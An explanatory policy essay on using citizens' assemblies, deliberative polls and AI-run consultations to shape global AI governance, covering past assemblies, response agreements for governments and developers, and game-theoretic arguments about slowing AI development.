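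Software that writes a group's conclusions has much more power. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher of public debate. Researchers at Google DeepMind described it in the journal *Science* in October 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these rankings, much as in an election, to find the statements with the widest appeal. Members then criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

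Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. That was impressive for a model of its day, and current models write far better. But all the participants were in Britain and wrote in English. A system that selects the statement with the widest appeal may also produce a platitude, because people who disagree on important questions can often agree on a vague sentence.

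Better writing doesn't solve this problem, and summaries of thousands of comments have other problems too. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that current tools tend to lose uncommon views, make people sound more united than they were and adopt the framing of the language most of them used. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into a general heading about "community impact", so the city wouldn't learn which community was affected or how.

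Organisers could test for this before they rely on a tool. They could write 1,000 sample comments in ten languages, put the same unusual objection into 20 of them, and check whether it appears in the summary. They could then repeat the test with the objection in Amharic instead of English. Weinberg argues that a tool should be disqualified if it protects minority views less well than human editors do. People should also read a random selection of the real comments. If 2% of participants hold a view, readers of 300 transcripts have a 99.8% chance of seeing it at least once, and they can ask why if the summary left it out.

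### Landemore's plan and its weak points

In her August 2026 essay, Landemore combines all these methods into a plan for what she calls a global constitution for AI. She credits the idea to Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine. Each of the plan's three stages would produce a text that people could use if there were no time for the next stage.

The first stage would use the chatbots people already have. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have about as many. The companies would ask their users what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Several models would draft the text, with a record of where their drafts differed. Landemore wants results for each region as well as for the world so that, for example, a Western concern with personal privacy would not hide an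 African or Indian emphasis on development and national control of data.

In the second stage, AI facilitators would run the online discussion of the draft. In the third stage, countries would combine their own assemblies with referendums where possible, and the United Nations would convene the final global assembly. Any resulting charter would rely on reputation rather than courts.

Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity, which is a weakness of the plan. But she notes that the men who wrote the first democratic constitutions left out women, and later generations corrected this. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because women waited a very long time to be included, and a decision to build systems that escape human control might be impossible to correct afterwards.

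A larger consultation doesn't correct the bias from leaving out people who don't use the platform. A platform with a billion users reaches about one person in eight. If 50% of its users and 65% of everyone else want strict limits on AI, the true global figure is about 63%, but the consultation would report 50% even if every user replied. The organisers could find the error by putting the same questions to 1,000 people near randomly chosen points on the map, by phone or with help from a local host. If the two results differed by more than a few percentage points, they should trust the smaller survey.

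Cultural bias is harder to detect. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. Reporting results by region would not solve this if the same models interpreted the answers from every region, and using several models would not solve it if they all shared the same bias. Bias can also enter earlier, through the questions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), which reviewed 44 papers and a pilot survey in six countries, found that surveys about AI tend to build in Western values and assumptions.

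To check the model's themes, organisers could ask readers in each region to sort a few hundred local interviews into their own themes before seeing the model's. If readers in Senegal find that many people objected to AI on religious grounds, but the model put the same interviews under "concerns about accuracy", the organisers will know what went wrong.

The most serious objection is the developers' control. Landemore asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to start the process, but her account of their record is discouraging. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways of consulting the public, but in her view it did nothing afterwards that matched its reach. Anthropic tested a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans in the same year, but a small internal team, advised by some outside experts, wrote the constitution it published in January 2026. Anthropic's own survey found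 that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

Organisers who refuse developers' money should be equally careful about accepting free access to a billion users, which is also a gift. It would be safest if the companies only showed their users an invitation, and an independent body wrote the questions, ran the interviews on an openly published model and kept the transcripts. Chinese companies would have to show the invitation too, and their users might reasonably fear that the government was reading their answers.

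Another drawback of Landemore's order of work is that people who receive a finished draft tend to edit it, and few will ask whether it should have been a different document. Members of the later assemblies might spend their time improving sentences that a model wrote from chatbot users' answers. It would be better to use the first stage to collect questions, reasons and disagreements, and leave the first draft to people who have argued with one another.

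### Combining the three formats

The costs in the table below are rough estimates. The assembly figure is the one for 100 members over 60 hours. The poll would have 2,000 participants in ten countries. Its estimate includes $180 each for a 12-hour weekend, $150 each for recruitment and equipment, $80,000 for a control group, $640,000 for local hosts to bring in 640 people who are offline, and $730,000 for everything else. The consultation estimate includes 80,000 interviews at $1 each, $100,000 to reach 1,000 people in other ways, $40,000 for human readers, and $275,000 for staff and evaluation. The poll and consultation estimates both include a 15% reserve.

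| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll | AI-run consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 100 people by lottery, including people who are offline | About 2,000 people, usually from online panels | 80,000 or more volunteers, mostly AI users |
| Depth | 60 hours of learning and argument across borders | A weekend on proposals that the organisers wrote | One conversation with a machine |
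| Speed | About four months to recruit and two to meet | A weekend, after weeks of recruitment | About a week |
| Cost | $3.0 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Product | Recommendations with reasons and dissents | Measured opinions before and after discussion | Themes, stories and questions |

The events are quick, but the analysis often takes months. Stanford published its reports on the 2023 and 2024 forums six months after the events, and its American report on wearables after seven. Anthropic took about three months. An organiser working to a summit deadline should publish the main tables within two or three weeks and the commentary later.

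For an assembly that opens in late April 2027, the consultation could take place in January. Its results would show the members which worries the convener's five sub-questions had missed and which kinds of witness people in different regions want to hear, though the members would be free to ignore the results.

The poll would come last, in the autumn, and would test the assembly's text on a larger public. Participants would discuss each recommendation alongside its minority report, so the strongest objections would come from people who had sat through the whole assembly. Half of the groups, chosen at random, could also read the majority's reasons. With 1,000 people in each half, support more than about five percentage points higher among those given the reasons would be good evidence that the reasons had persuaded people outside the assembly.

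Suppose that 80% of the poll's participants then supported inspectors with the power to stop training, but only 45% wanted them to work for an international body. The assembly's members could consider this when they met again after six months, and either explain why they still disagreed or propose a different employer for the inspectors. They shouldn't have to defer to the poll, because they would have spent five times as long on the subject as its participants. Some cooperation of this kind already exists. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project announced a round of its dialogues to accompany the 2025 industry forum.

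The three formats together would cost about $6 million, less than half the price of an assembly with 1,000 members. China would be the hardest place to hold the poll, and the Chinese authorities might refuse permission or insist on choosing the participants. In that case the organisers should hold the poll in the other nine countries and say plainly that they don't know what the Chinese public would think.

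## Getting the results to those who decide

Docking means connecting an assembly's work to an existing decision-making process. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly used the word for their unofficial link to COP26. No government or UN body had commissioned the assembly, so nobody at the conference had agreed to receive, discuss or answer its People's Declaration.

### What the 2021 assembly achieved at COP26

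UN climate conferences host talks and panels alongside the negotiations, in a "blue zone" for accredited delegates, observers and journalists and a "green zone" open to anyone. Curato and colleagues report that the assembly featured in five events in the blue zone and two in the green zone. At the launch on 1 November, members read the Declaration aloud over Zoom. The speakers included Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, and Laurence Tubiana, who helped to design the Paris Agreement. The recording became the third most-watched green-zone session on the conference's YouTube channel, with about 7,800 views by April 2023.

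This was good access for a project that hardly anyone had heard of a year earlier. The UN secretary-general and Alok Sharma, the president of COP26, also endorsed the assembly. But Sturgeon's government had no seat of its own in the negotiations, and the endorsements did not commit anyone to respond to the assembly. The evaluators found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. Most of the members they surveyed did not feel that world leaders had addressed the issues that mattered to them.

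The timing was bad, because the members presented an interim draft on the second day of the conference and ratified the final text five weeks after the conference closed. The wording was also too general for negotiators, who argue over particular agenda items. This was partly deliberate, because the experts advising the assembly thought citizens should give moral guidance and leave detailed policy to specialists. Curato and colleagues suggest choosing one item under negotiation on which ordinary people's moral judgement would carry weight.

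The organisers had not prioritised direct influence. Several assumed that institutions would ignore the recommendations, so they concentrated on publicity, but then had too little time and money for it. They knew how to run assemblies but had few contacts in climate diplomacy. One described the team as "governance people, not climate people". They later presented the work at two UN environment meetings but could not campaign at the talks in Bonn, where negotiators prepare for each COP.

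The organisers' public aims varied. Their website described an assembly meant to influence COP26, and their press pack promised at least two assemblies within three years that would have a "profound and positive impact" on climate decisions. Elsewhere they called 2021 a prototyping year, and their report a year later described a pilot to prove that a global assembly was possible. The assembly achieved that last aim. But members had joined while the website was promising influence, and some were frustrated when they saw none.

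The clearest effects were on the members. In the evaluators' survey, 97% of respondents called the experience very or quite valuable, and one member changed careers to work for an environmental organisation. The wider public heard much less about the assembly. The evaluators found 56 English-language online articles, of which only 8% included members' views, while 34% included the organisers'. A search in other languages would have found more articles.

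### The Citizens' Track at COP30 and COP31

Brazil, which presided over COP30 in Belém, seemed to offer the official link that the first assembly had lacked. The Brazilian government had supported the coalition behind the second assembly since its launch in New York in 2024, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *COP30* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the presidency launched a Citizens' Track, meant to connect local community assemblies and a permanent global assembly to the UN climate talks.

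*COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025), a press release from the Iswe Foundation, promised citizens a "direct, formal role" in shaping international climate policy. It said a programme director at COP30 had confirmed that the findings would be formally presented in Bonn in mid-2026. The launch invitation, Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*, also mentioned a report to COP31.

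| Promise in November 2025 | What the public record shows by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A global assembly on food and climate | Delivered: 105 members agreed on 22 calls in March 2026 |
| A direct, formal role in climate policy | The presidency's final report doesn't mention the track |
| A formal presentation in Bonn | The organisers describe sharing the calls in London in June, but their news page has no item on a presentation in Bonn |
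| A report to COP31 | No confirmed presentation or reply |
| More than 100,000 participants in 30 countries in the first cycle | The organisers' page on the assembly gives no total |

The organisers may have presented the calls in Bonn or Antalya without writing about it, so the gaps in the table don't prove that Brazil broke its promise. The COP30 Presidency's *COP30 Executive Report* (2026) is stronger evidence, because it lists the conference's decisions, its events for children and even the number of bus passengers, but not the Citizens' Track or the Global Citizens' Assembly. The launch took place under the Action Agenda, the part of the conference for voluntary initiatives, so an invitation given there created no right to speak in the negotiations and didn't oblige governments to answer.

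Even a sincere invitation from one presidency may not last into the next. Türkiye was preparing the programme for COP31 while Brazil was still in office. The agenda it launched in June 2026 had ten themes, including food security, so the assembly's proposals were clearly relevant. But the passage on food in the COP31 Presidency (2026) letter to governments covers resilient farming and water management. It doesn't mention the assembly, or farm subsidies and industrial animal farming, on which the members had made some of their most specific demands.

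COP31 ended in November without agreement on a joint outcome document, according to Bianet's *COP31* (2026), so the calls could not have been included in one. On their page about the calls, the organisers present them as support for deliberation "at all levels", from local communities to global processes, and name nobody who has to respond. Their article *Why the COP process needs a Citizens' Track* describes the assembly as a first step towards a formal track, which is more accurate than the description in the press release.

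The second assembly therefore had a better text and a friendlier host than the first, but still had no guarantee of a reply. An assembly on AI would need a written promise of a reply from people who will still be in office when it is due.

### What happens when a government commissions the work

Ireland's experience shows how much it can help to plan in advance how an assembly's recommendations will reach decision-makers. The parliamentary resolution that set up its Citizens' Assembly in 2016 required the government to respond to every recommendation and to give a date for any referendum it accepted. The assembly's 99 members voted on abortion in April 2017. A parliamentary committee examined their proposals that autumn and rejected some, including abortion for serious but non-fatal fetal abnormalities. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, and a new law took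 effect the following January.

The same assembly also considered climate change, ageing, referendums and fixed-term parliaments. Its climate proposals influenced a government plan in 2019, but those on referendums and parliamentary terms led to little. One of its five topics led to a referendum, the strictest measure of success. An earlier Irish convention, a third of whose members were politicians, did better on this measure. By the end of 2018, voters had decided on three of its proposals in referendums and approved two, including same-sex marriage.

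A government that promises to respond to an assembly's recommendations can still change their wording, though. Ireland's later assembly on gender equality wanted the constitution to oblige the state to support care, both at home and in the wider community. In March 2024 the government put a weaker version to voters, covering only care within families, and 74% rejected it. That result doesn't show how voters would have responded to the assembly's version.

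President Macron promised that the proposals of France's climate convention would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. When the members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020, he accepted all but three. The following year, parliament passed a climate law that included many of them in weakened form.

Rich Wilson writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that several of the 149 proposals are now law. Nobody disputes that, but estimates of how many the government carried out differ widely. Ministers counted every proposal that was at least partly under way. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only those the government had adopted unchanged. A few years later, researchers connected with the London School of Economics counted full and partial adoption separately.

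| Who counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| French ministers, 2020 to 2021 | Carried out or under way, in full or in part | More than 100 of 146 |
| Reporterre, March 2021 | Taken up unchanged | About 10% of 149 |
| London researchers, 2024 | Adopted in full | About 20% |
| London researchers, 2024 | Adopted in part or by another measure | About another 50% |

A supporter could therefore use this research to report that about 70% of the proposals had some effect, and a critic could use it to report that the government ignored or altered about 80%. At their last session, in February 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account. They were judging it against the promise of "without filter", which no president could keep alone because parliament can amend any bill.

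The European Union has more experience of working across borders. In 2021 and 2022, its Conference on the Future of Europe held four citizens' panels of 200 people each. According to *The European Citizens' Assembly* (Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2023), the panels met for about six days and worked in 24 languages. Twenty members of each panel then joined politicians in the conference's plenary, where they could defend their ideas while others were still changing them. The conference produced 49 proposals containing more than 300 measures. In its response, the European Commission sorted its actions into those that already existed, those it had proposed, those it had planned and new ones. This sorting was honest, but it let the Commission answer many requests by pointing to things it was already doing.

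The Commission has since run further panels before proposing particular policies. One panel of about 150 people discussed food waste in the winter of 2022 to 2023 and made 23 recommendations. In July 2023 the Commission proposed binding targets, including a 30% cut in waste per person from shops, restaurants and homes by 2030, and attached the panel's recommendations. But it had already announced in 2020 that it would propose such targets, so the law did not originate with the panel, though the panel may have strengthened the case for it or improved the details.

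Berg and colleagues argue that only a permanent assembly can stop institutions from convening citizens when and how it suits them. They propose one for Europe that shares power with the other EU institutions, since a merely advisory one could raise false hopes. One of their models is Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a permanent council of citizens has organised assemblies since 2019. After each assembly, a parliamentary committee and the responsible minister must say in public which recommendations they will carry out and give reasons for refusing the others. They report on progress within about a year.

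Commissioned assemblies get closer to decisions, partly because the commissioner chooses a question it can act on, but this gives citizens less control over the agenda. One of the 2021 organisers told Curato and colleagues that the more freely citizens set their own agenda, the further they may move from any specific policy discussion. An assembly on AI could reduce this conflict by keeping its own question and addressing each recommendation to a particular institution.

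### Where an assembly on AI could dock

More than 2,000 people from different regions and sectors took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026, *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*). Supporters of citizen deliberation got some access. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* lists a written submission, a speech at an informal consultation and a booth at a neighbouring exhibition. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, they also held a workshop inside the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters (Davies, 2026, *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*).

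The UN let these campaigners take part, but as organisations speaking on behalf of the public. None of these activities gave people chosen by lottery a place in the official programme. In a white paper published that week, the Citizens' Track on AI asked those who lead AI governance to create "docking points", where they would hear, consider and engage with the results of public deliberation. On 31 July the campaign followed this with recommendations for the next Dialogue, which it describes as practical steps to support a citizens' track. An assembly should ask for something more exact, because an official can hear, consider and engage with a recommendation without accepting or rejecting it.

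The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). An assembly that opened on 24 April would be only in its second week and have nothing to present. Its organisers could instead use the meeting to secure a promise from the Dialogue's co-chairs to set a date for receiving the assembly's results and to publish a reply. Former members of the food and climate assembly could make the request, after explaining what happened to their own 22 calls.

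**The AI summit in Geneva.** On the same timetable, members would vote on the weekend of 12 and 13 June, eight days before the summit opens. By then, diplomats will have agreed on most of any joint statement. The assembly could send them draft recommendations in early June, marked as unfinished, but it shouldn't repeat the 2021 mistake of treating a draft as its main contribution. It would be more useful to give governments and companies the final text at the summit and start the time limit for their replies there.

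Summits can also get promises from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers, including one from China, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they had chosen them. They agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments. An assembly could ask the companies to treat it as a trusted actor and to explain any difference between their risk limits and the ones it recommends.

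**National regulators.** When an American federal agency proposes a regulation, anyone may comment, and the agency must respond to significant comments or risk losing in court. An assembly could therefore get a reasoned answer without being invited, but only if an agency was making a formal rule on the subject. The procedure doesn't apply to voluntary agreements between the government and developers. China's internet regulator also publishes draft AI rules for comment, and it softened its 2023 rules on generative AI after taking comments, but it doesn't have to answer each one.

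In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. The Commission's AI Office expects to review the code at least every two years. If the assembly recommended a new condition for training more capable systems, the next review would be a good time to propose it. The recommendation would have to be specific enough for officials to know which paragraph of the code to change.

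**Developers' published rules.** The leading developers publish two kinds of document that an assembly might try to change. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how models should behave, for example when a user asks for dangerous information. Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describe which tests and safeguards a more capable model requires. The proposed assembly is about the conditions for building more capable models, so it should send most of its recommendations to the people responsible for the safety frameworks.

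OpenAI has set a small precedent for responding publicly to this kind of input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank model answers, compared their preferences with its Model Spec, and published changes it had made and some it had declined. But the company chose the examples and interpreted the results, and the participants never drafted a recommendation together. OpenAI could respond in the same way to an assembly's recommendations on its safety framework, though accepting them might require much larger concessions.

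### A response agreement

The organisers should ask governments and developers to sign a response agreement before the final lottery in April 2027. Nobody will then know what the members are going to recommend, so signing is a promise to answer and not an endorsement. The agreement could be short:

Each signatory names a recipient, who is a minister or senior executive who will answer for it, and a deputy in case that person leaves. By 18 June 2027, the assembly publishes its recommendations, vote counts and minority reports, and marks which signatories each recommendation is for. Each signatory publishes its reply by 20 September 2027. For each recommendation addressed to it, the signatory answers "yes", "yes, with changes", "yes, if others do the same" or "no", and gives its reasons. If the answer is any form of yes, it also says who will act and by when. Ten assembly members present the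 recommendations at or near the Geneva summit, and in October 2027 each recipient answers their questions for two hours in public, with interpretation. In June 2028, independent researchers publish a tracker showing what each signatory has done. Signatories may add comments but may not change the findings. No signatory has to accept a recommendation, but if it misses the deadline for replying, the tracker will show "no reply".

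Ninety days is long enough for a ministry to consult other departments and short enough for most of the same people to be in their jobs. The October hearings matter because written replies can avoid the difficult part of a recommendation. Suppose the members voted that inspectors could stop the training of a more capable system until its developer showed that people could control it. A company might write:

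*We welcome this valuable contribution and share the assembly's commitment to safety.*

This would count as no reply. A proper refusal might read:

*No. We will let inspectors see our test results before training, but we will not let them stop it, because a delay of even a month could put us behind competitors who have no inspectors. We would reconsider if the three other leading developers accepted the same rule.*

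The members might dislike this answer, but they could ask how the company arrived at one month and put its condition to the other developers. If all four replied that they would accept inspections provided the rest did, the public would know that an agreement was within reach and that each company was waiting for the others. The option "yes, if others do the same" could therefore give rivals some of the assurance that Landemore and Tang think they lack.

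The agreement requires each recipient to explain its response, but not to give the recommendations any particular weight. Its obvious weakness is that the US and Chinese governments may refuse to sign. The organisers should invite them anyway, send them the results and list them on the tracker as "invited, did not sign". The states that convene the assembly would have to sign, or their invitation would mean little. At least one American and one Chinese developer should sign too. If too few recipients had signed by April, the organisers should tell the members before they start that nobody powerful has promised to answer. Some might reasonably decide that taking part isn't worth 60 hours of their time.

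### Choosing the delegates

In 2021 the organisers travelled to Glasgow while the members, who had been chosen by lottery, appeared on a screen. That avoided visas and flights for the members, but it meant that only the organisers met officials in the corridors. An AI assembly should send members, with interpreters, and let organisers speak only about how the assembly worked.

The members could draw eight delegates by lot from those who volunteered, and those who wrote minority reports could choose two more. All ten would present the agreed text and vote counts before giving any personal views. Anyone who might face trouble at home for criticising a government should be able to decline without explanation or take part without being shown on camera. Delegates also need a day's practice with someone who has worked in a ministry, because an experienced official can use up a two-hour hearing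 by giving long answers to easy questions.

The follow-up would fit within the $200,000 set aside for it in the earlier estimate. Ten delegates at $4,000 each would cost $40,000, and two half-time researchers would cost $70,000 for a year. That would leave $90,000 for the hearings, interpreters and another online meeting of all the members in December 2027, once they had read the replies.

### Keeping an honest count

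A tracker can mislead as easily as the French figures do unless the researchers set their categories in advance. Suppose the assembly makes 20 recommendations and, after a year, they stand as follows.

| Status in June 2028 | Recommendations |
|---|---:|
| Carried out as written | 4 |
| Carried out with changes | 5 |
| Accepted but not yet carried out | 4 |
| Refused with reasons | 5 |
| No reply | 2 |

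The organisers could announce that recipients had accepted 65% of the recommendations, or that they had replied to 90%. A critic could say that recipients had carried out only 20% as written. All three figures would be correct, so the tracker should publish the whole table rather than a single score.

It should also show what would have happened anyway. The researchers could save a copy of each signatory's published plans on the day the assembly opens. If the signatories carried out four recommendations as written, but three were already in those plans, the assembly could take credit for at most one, although it may have made the other three harder to abandon. The researchers could also look for evidence in the replies. If a regulator changed a draft rule after the hearing and cited the assembly's reasons, that would be much better evidence of influence than a company announcing a policy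 it had been preparing for a year.

Recommendations also differ in importance. A developer could carry out ten easy ones, such as publishing a summary in more languages, and refuse the one on stopping training. Before they go home, the members should therefore choose the five recommendations they care about most, and the tracker should list those first. For each, it would show the reply, the promised date, evidence of what had been done and a comment from the members. Readers anywhere could then see within a few minutes which promises had been kept.

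## Authority or symbolic weight

A minister who has signed a response agreement must explain any rejection of an assembly's recommendations but can still reject them all. An assembly would have authority only if governments or developers treated its conclusions as a reason to act even when they disagreed with them. People often treat a doctor's advice this way, though the doctor cannot enforce it. They have grounds for trusting the doctor, and an assembly of a hundred people chosen by lottery would have to give governments or developers grounds for trusting it.

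### Five degrees of weight

An assembly could matter without having authority. Organisers who promise members "influence" could mean any of the following, except perhaps the last.

| Weight | What a government or developer has to do | What would create it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding power | Obey | A treaty, a law or a company's own charter |
| Right to a reasoned reply | Accept or refuse in public, with reasons | A signed agreement, or a rule like Ostbelgien's |
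| Agenda-setting | Discuss the subject | A chair or minister who puts it on the programme |
| Reference point | Nothing, but others will quote the text against it | A clear text that lasting organisations adopt |
| Symbol alone | Nothing | Holding the assembly |

A citizens' assembly can gain binding power only if whoever holds that power agrees to give it up. An article from Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or to replace the board with one. OpenAI's business was already meant to answer to a board that puts humanity first, so the proposal would change the board's members more than its purpose. Members who could stop a training run would have far more than symbolic weight, but they would control only one company. If they held it back while its rivals carried on, a rival might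 take the lead.

A right to a reply commits the recipient to much less, though it makes it harder for them to hide a poor reason for refusing. Agenda-setting commits the recipient to even less, because a chair who puts the assembly's text on a summit's programme hasn't promised that anyone will agree with it. When the Citizens' Track on AI seeks a regular place for public deliberation at international meetings, it is mainly asking for agenda-setting. One friendly official can grant this, but the next may not continue it, as the food and climate assembly found.

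The assembly's recommendations can serve as a reference point without any official's consent. If a trade union, a church, a group of AI researchers and a small state all quoted the same sentence, a developer would face the same demand from all four. The sentence has to be specific enough that a developer could clearly violate it, such as a ban on training more capable systems without inspectors.

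The 2021 assembly probably had little more than symbolic weight with governments. It gave later organisers a precedent, but no minister faced consequences for ignoring it.

### Why it might deserve authority

Part of the case for a global assembly is that decisions about AI affect people who have no say in them. A nurse in Kenya can't vote for the American officials who regulate OpenAI, or influence the Chinese ones who regulate its competitors, but she would suffer along with everyone else if a system escaped human control. Many supporters of global democracy hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A narrower principle gives a say only to those who have to obey the decision. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that democracy can extend beyond the state without giving up the narrower principle. Even under that principle,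 the nurse would have a claim to a say once an international agreement on AI applied in Kenya. But neither principle shows that the particular hundred people chosen for an assembly can speak for her.

Independence is another ground for trust. A president who slows AI development loses support before the next election, while many of the people who benefit live abroad or are still children. A chief executive who slows it has to explain the lost revenue to investors. Assembly members don't have to win re-election or answer to shareholders. Landemore draws a much more radical conclusion from this kind of contrast. *The Nation*'s (2026) review of her latest book, *Politics Without Politicians*, describes her solution to the flaws of elected government as throwing the politicians out. The case for an advisory assembly on AI requires only the more modest claim that people who aren't seeking re-election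 may notice something that politicians have reason to overlook.

### The comparison with the Universal Declaration

Landemore's August 2026 essay gives the most developed account of how a text without legal force could gain influence. She compares her proposed constitution for AI with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained weight over decades. Governments would invoke the AI constitution, campaigners would cite it, and states that flouted it would damage their reputations. She admits that many governments violate the Universal Declaration daily, but argues that a shared norm, even one that states often break, gives a coalition something to organise around. She adds that at present neither the norm nor the coalition exists.

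Dissidents in communist Czechoslovakia founded Charter 77 to demand that their government respect human rights agreements it had accepted. They had no power to enforce the agreements, but they could quote the government's own commitments back to it.

They could do that because the government had signed. The Universal Declaration also began with the backing of states. In December 1948, 48 of them voted for it in the UN General Assembly, none voted against and eight abstained. An assembly's text would begin with votes by private individuals. Landemore envisions a charter that would also draw on a mass consultation and many national assemblies, so the text of one global assembly would start with even less support than that charter. To get closer to Charter 77's position, campaigners would need at least some governments or developers to accept a recommendation in writing.

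The timescale is also discouraging. The Universal Declaration was adopted in 1948, but its rights became binding treaty law only in 1976, through two treaties that states had to ratify. At that pace, a text from 2027 would become binding in 2055. States can also avoid the obligations they find less comfortable. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic and social rights.

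Landemore expects states or companies that refuse to take part to suffer more than reputational damage. They could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. This might worry a middle-sized country that depends on imported chips, but it is a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. A coalition of states would have to impose the penalties, because an assembly has no chips to withhold.

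### Pacing as a stag hunt

An assembly could matter much sooner if the rivals already wanted to slow down and needed only reassurance. Landemore and Tang argued in September 2026 that this was roughly the case. When Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, he also promised independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on Washington to back an international slowdown, but the race continued.

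Landemore and Tang see a race among American developers within a larger race between the United States and China. American labs and officials oppose binding rules mainly on the grounds that China would win if they slowed down. Ending the race between the countries would therefore remove the best excuse for the race between the companies.

They compare both races to the stag hunt, in which hunters wait for the stag if they trust one another and chase a hare if they don't. Made-up payoffs show how much trust it takes to wait. Each number is what one side gets, and higher is better.

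| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| You pace | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If you are sure what the rival will do, you do better by doing the same. Pacing gets you 4 rather than 3 if the rival paces, and racing gets you 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Usually you aren't sure, so let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. When *p* is 60%, racing is better, with an average of 2.6 against 2.4. When *p* is 70%, pacing is better, with 2.8 against 2.7. A small rise in trust can therefore change what a cautious government does.

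If racing alone is instead worth 5, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p*, and pacing would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by cheating and 4 by keeping its word. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness cannot solve it by reassuring people.

Much therefore depends on whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to obey its makers and give them a lasting advantage over every other country would value racing alone at 5 or more. The disagreement is partly about whether engineers can control such a system, which experts dispute. American and Chinese officials could also value racing alone differently. If American officials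 put it at 3 but suspect that Chinese officials put it at 5, they have good reason not to trust their counterparts.

Trust also becomes harder with more developers. Suppose there are four leading developers and the slowdown works only if all of them keep to it. Each then needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other three will all hold back. If those three decide independently, each has to be about 87% likely to hold back.

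### Whether an assembly could raise trust without inspectors

The evaluators promised in September would provide some of the verification that Landemore and Tang want in addition to a credible witness. But the labs would hire the evaluators and set the limits they judge against, and that arrangement can't reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government.

An assembly could help set limits on AI development. If people from a wide range of countries decided what a developer must show before going further, no company could choose a standard that its own models happened to meet. Members could also insist that evaluators come from several countries and publish their disagreements. But they could not detect violations, such as a government training a forbidden system in a military data centre.

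A promise made in front of an assembly is weak evidence by itself. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China intends to pace its AI development rather than race. They expect China to sign the assembly's text 90% of the time if it intends to pace and 70% of the time if it intends to race, because signing is easy. A signature should then raise their trust only to 56%. Now suppose inspectors visit, and an honest country passes 95% of the time and a cheating one 20% of the time. A pass should raise trust from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but a signal that is hard to fake is stronger evidence than an easy one, whatever the exact figures.

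Inspection also lets a country discover early that its rival is racing and resume its own work before falling far behind. If this raises the payoff for pacing alone from 0 to 1, pacing becomes worthwhile at 50% trust instead of 67%.

Public anger could also change the payoffs. If a government lost half a point for breaking a promise to the assembly, the payoff from racing alone would be 2.5, and the necessary trust would fall to 57%. In the harder case, where the payoff from racing alone is 5, no level of trust would be enough unless the penalty were more than one point. Voters could punish an American president for breaking such a promise far more easily than Chinese citizens could punish their leaders, though in both countries somebody would first have to discover the breach.

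An assembly without inspectors is therefore unlikely to provide the assurance that Landemore and Tang want. If the assembly helped set the limits and the inspectors answered to several states, rivals might find it easier to accept the inspectors' findings. Both governments would still have to find the assembly credible, and flaws in how its Chinese members were selected, for example, could prevent that.

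### Lafont's objection to deferring to strangers

Lafont has written the best-known philosophical case against giving mini-publics power. She objects to what she calls politically blind deference, in which people defer to a decision with no reason to expect it to match the one they would have made themselves, given the relevant information. A voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense.

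Lafont argues that when an assembly's verdict is less than unanimous, outsiders have no reason to think that the majority shares their values and the minority doesn't, unless they know something more. Suppose an assembly votes by 54 to 37 for an international inspectorate, with 9 abstentions. Supporters might tell a woman in Brazil to trust the result because the members were ordinary people like her, but that is also true of the 37 who voted against it.

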